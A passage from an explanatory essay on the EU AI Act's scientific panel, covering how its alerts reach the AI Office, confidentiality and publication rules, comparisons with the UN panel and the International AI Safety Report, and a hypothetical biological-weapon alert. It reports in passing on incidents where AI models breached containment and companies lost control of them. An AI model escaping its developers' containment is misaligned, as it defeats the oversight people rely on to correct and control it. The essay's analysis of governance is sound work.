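5. The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its powers. It can demand information, evaluate the model, or ask the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Before it starts, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

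Mishcon's *Recital 163*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text, Article 90, is weaker and says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

If the AI Office refuses to request a company's documents, it must give the panel its reasons. The Regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, or expressly require it to tell the member states about an alert on which it takes no action. More than half of the panel could therefore warn of a serious danger, and the warning might be known only to the panel and the officials who rejected it.

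### Is an alert public?

Article 12 of the Regulation requires the secretariat to publish without undue delay the members' names, CVs and declarations, the panel's rules of procedure, the participants and conclusions of hearings, and the panel's opinions and recommendations. The article does not mention alerts.

A supporter of publication could argue that an alert is a kind of opinion. The Regulation covers opinions that the panel gives as part of its official tasks, and those tasks include alerting the AI Office, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, a copy of the article that created the panel. But the Regulation gives alerts their own chapter and secure channel, which suggests that they are separate from opinions. The second reading seems slightly stronger, because the Commission could easily have added alerts to the list if it had wanted them published.

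Even on the first reading, the secretariat could withhold an alert that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". This list doesn't include information that could help someone make a weapon, but the general duty of confidentiality probably covers it, since the European Commission's *Recital 167* says the duty should protect public and national security as well as companies' secrets.

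The Regulation has no rules on publishing votes, dissent or minutes, or on admitting the public to meetings. The EU's medicines committee publishes the names and reasons of members who disagree with an opinion, so an EU body can make dissent public. An outsider could request an alert under the EU's general law on access to documents, but would first have to suspect that the alert existed, and the law has exceptions for public security, commercial interests and investigations.

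### What may members say?

Members "shall not divulge any information of a confidential nature" that they learn through the panel's work. They sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss them for breaking it.

Panel members can probably discuss published research and give their general views on AI. It is much less clear whether a member could say that the panel had sent an alert, or that she had voted against it, because the Regulation doesn't define what is confidential. A careful member would probably say nothing about either, especially as the Commission both receives the alerts and decides on dismissals.

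According to *Article 78*, an online guide to the Act's main confidentiality article, the confidentiality duty does not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission and national authorities over "the dissemination of warnings". The Commission could therefore warn the public about a model. The passage doesn't mention individual experts. If a panel member thought the AI Office had made a dangerous mistake by closing an alert, the Regulation would give her no independent official to complain to. Michael Osterholm had the same problem in the bird flu dispute.

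### The panel's first six months

The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists all 60 members and links to their biographies and declarations of interest. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't cover jobs that ended just before the term began, so readers have to look for those in the declarations.

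On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. It held its second regular meeting on 23 November, and two days later the European Commission published a notice about it, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. According to the notice, the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The notice also lists the risks members discussed, including chemical and biological ones.

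That is a useful amount to publish within two days, and it names the companies. But it reads like a press release and doesn't record who attended, which questions came from the panel, or whether members disagreed. It also doesn't mention an alert, so the panel seems to have influenced the AI Office without one.

Neither the web page nor the notice mentions any rules of procedure, opinions or alerts. The panel may not have adopted its rules yet, or the Commission may have been slow to post them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body that includes industry and civil society, was set up on the same day and adopted its rules on 16 November. The absence of a published alert is harder to interpret because the Commission may have no duty to publish one, so the public can't tell whether there have been any.

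The panel's rules of procedure could fill many of these gaps without a change in the law. For example, they could require simultaneous voting or require every alert to record any dissent. The rules must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel could approve alerts this way, outsiders would not know how many members had considered the evidence. The panel adopts its rules by simple majority, but the secretariat must propose them and agree to them. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, so it has a say in how much the panel can reveal about its dealings with the AI Office.

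### Two bodies that review research

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel produces an annual summary report, which should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or institution.

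The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution therefore lets governments question the panel's leaders in public, but it leaves the panel to decide how to handle drafts and internal disagreement.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that the UK hosted in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who is also on the European Commission's list of panel members. More than 100 experts contribute. Outside reviewers and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organizations comment on the drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the final text. The report names its contributors, cites its evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

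The report, like the minutes of many British committees, describes where experts disagree, usually without naming who holds which view. But readers can't tell which objections the writers rejected during drafting.

| Item | EU scientific panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Public | Public | Contributors named in the report |
| Members' interests | Declarations published | Members must disclose conflicts; the resolution leaves publication unsaid | Contributors' affiliations listed in the report |
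| Evidence | Company documents limited to three members; otherwise unsaid | Existing research | Cited in the report |
| Discussion | Public access unsaid; participants and conclusions of hearings published | Unsaid, apart from the co-chairs' dialogue with the General Assembly | Drafting takes place in private |
| Votes | An alert needs a majority of all members; publication unsaid | Unsaid | The chair and writers decide on the text |
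| Minutes | Unsaid | Unsaid | None in the report |
| Final advice | Opinions and recommendations published, with exceptions; alerts unsaid | Annual report | Published in full |

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report can publish their advice easily because they mostly summarize others' published research. The EU panel may have to judge a single model quickly, using secret or dangerous evidence, and a company could lose a lot of money if officials accept the panel's judgment. Its rules need to be more detailed than those of the other two, but they don't cover the most important part of its work.

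### A hypothetical alert about a biological weapon

Suppose two members of the EU panel learn of an unpublished trial in which beginners with access to a new AI model did far better at laboratory work than a control group. The model is already on sale in Europe. The members suspect it could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, so they draft an alert. They decide not to ask for the company's documents first, because the AI Office could take two weeks to answer and the company would then need time to respond.

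On day 10 the panel votes 36–14 for the alert, with ten members not voting. The 14 think the trial was too small. The AI Office receives the alert the same day and has until day 24 to decide, unless it asks for more information.

| Time | If the AI Office acts | If it closes the alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days 1 to 10 | The public learns nothing, unless the panel holds a hearing | The same |
| Day 24 | The Commission may announce that it is questioning the company, but the panel's rules don't require this | Neither the panel nor the public has to receive an explanation |
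| The following weeks | An order to keep the model off the market would be hard to miss; a private evaluation would not | Nothing, unless somebody leaks the alert |
| Months later | The public may learn more from a formal decision, if there is one | Other researchers may publish similar results, but nobody outside would know that the panel had given a warning |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, sets out the Commission's powers if it acts. The Commission can demand access to the model's source code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and can make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a new call for applicants.

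In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, but only if the company appears to have broken the Act. Evidence that the model is dangerous may not be enough by itself. If the Commission proposes a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The company can see much of the Commission's file but not the panel's internal documents, so even the company might never learn that 14 members had opposed the alert.

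The most likely precedent for an early announcement is from November 2026, when the Commission confirmed that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that news coverage had already made famous. The Commission might be much less willing to reveal a danger that nobody outside it had heard about.

Some secrecy would be justified at first, because if the panel announced its alert on day 10, it would tell potential attackers which model to try while they could still use it. Once the company has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model, this reason is much weaker, and the Commission could publish the panel's conclusion, the 36–14 vote and both sides' reasons, without the laboratory details.

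The decision is harder if the AI Office closes the alert. If the Office is right that the model isn't dangerous, publishing the panel's conclusion would mainly hurt the company's reputation, and the Commission could limit the damage by publishing its own reasons. If the Office is wrong, secrecy might keep some attackers from learning of the danger, but outside experts couldn't correct the mistake. The Commission could reasonably wait a few weeks while a small group of cleared experts checked its decision, but keeping the whole disagreement secret for years would be hard to defend.

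If the company planned to release the model's weights on day 20 for anyone to download, the AI Office could meet its two-week deadline and still be four days too late to stop the release.
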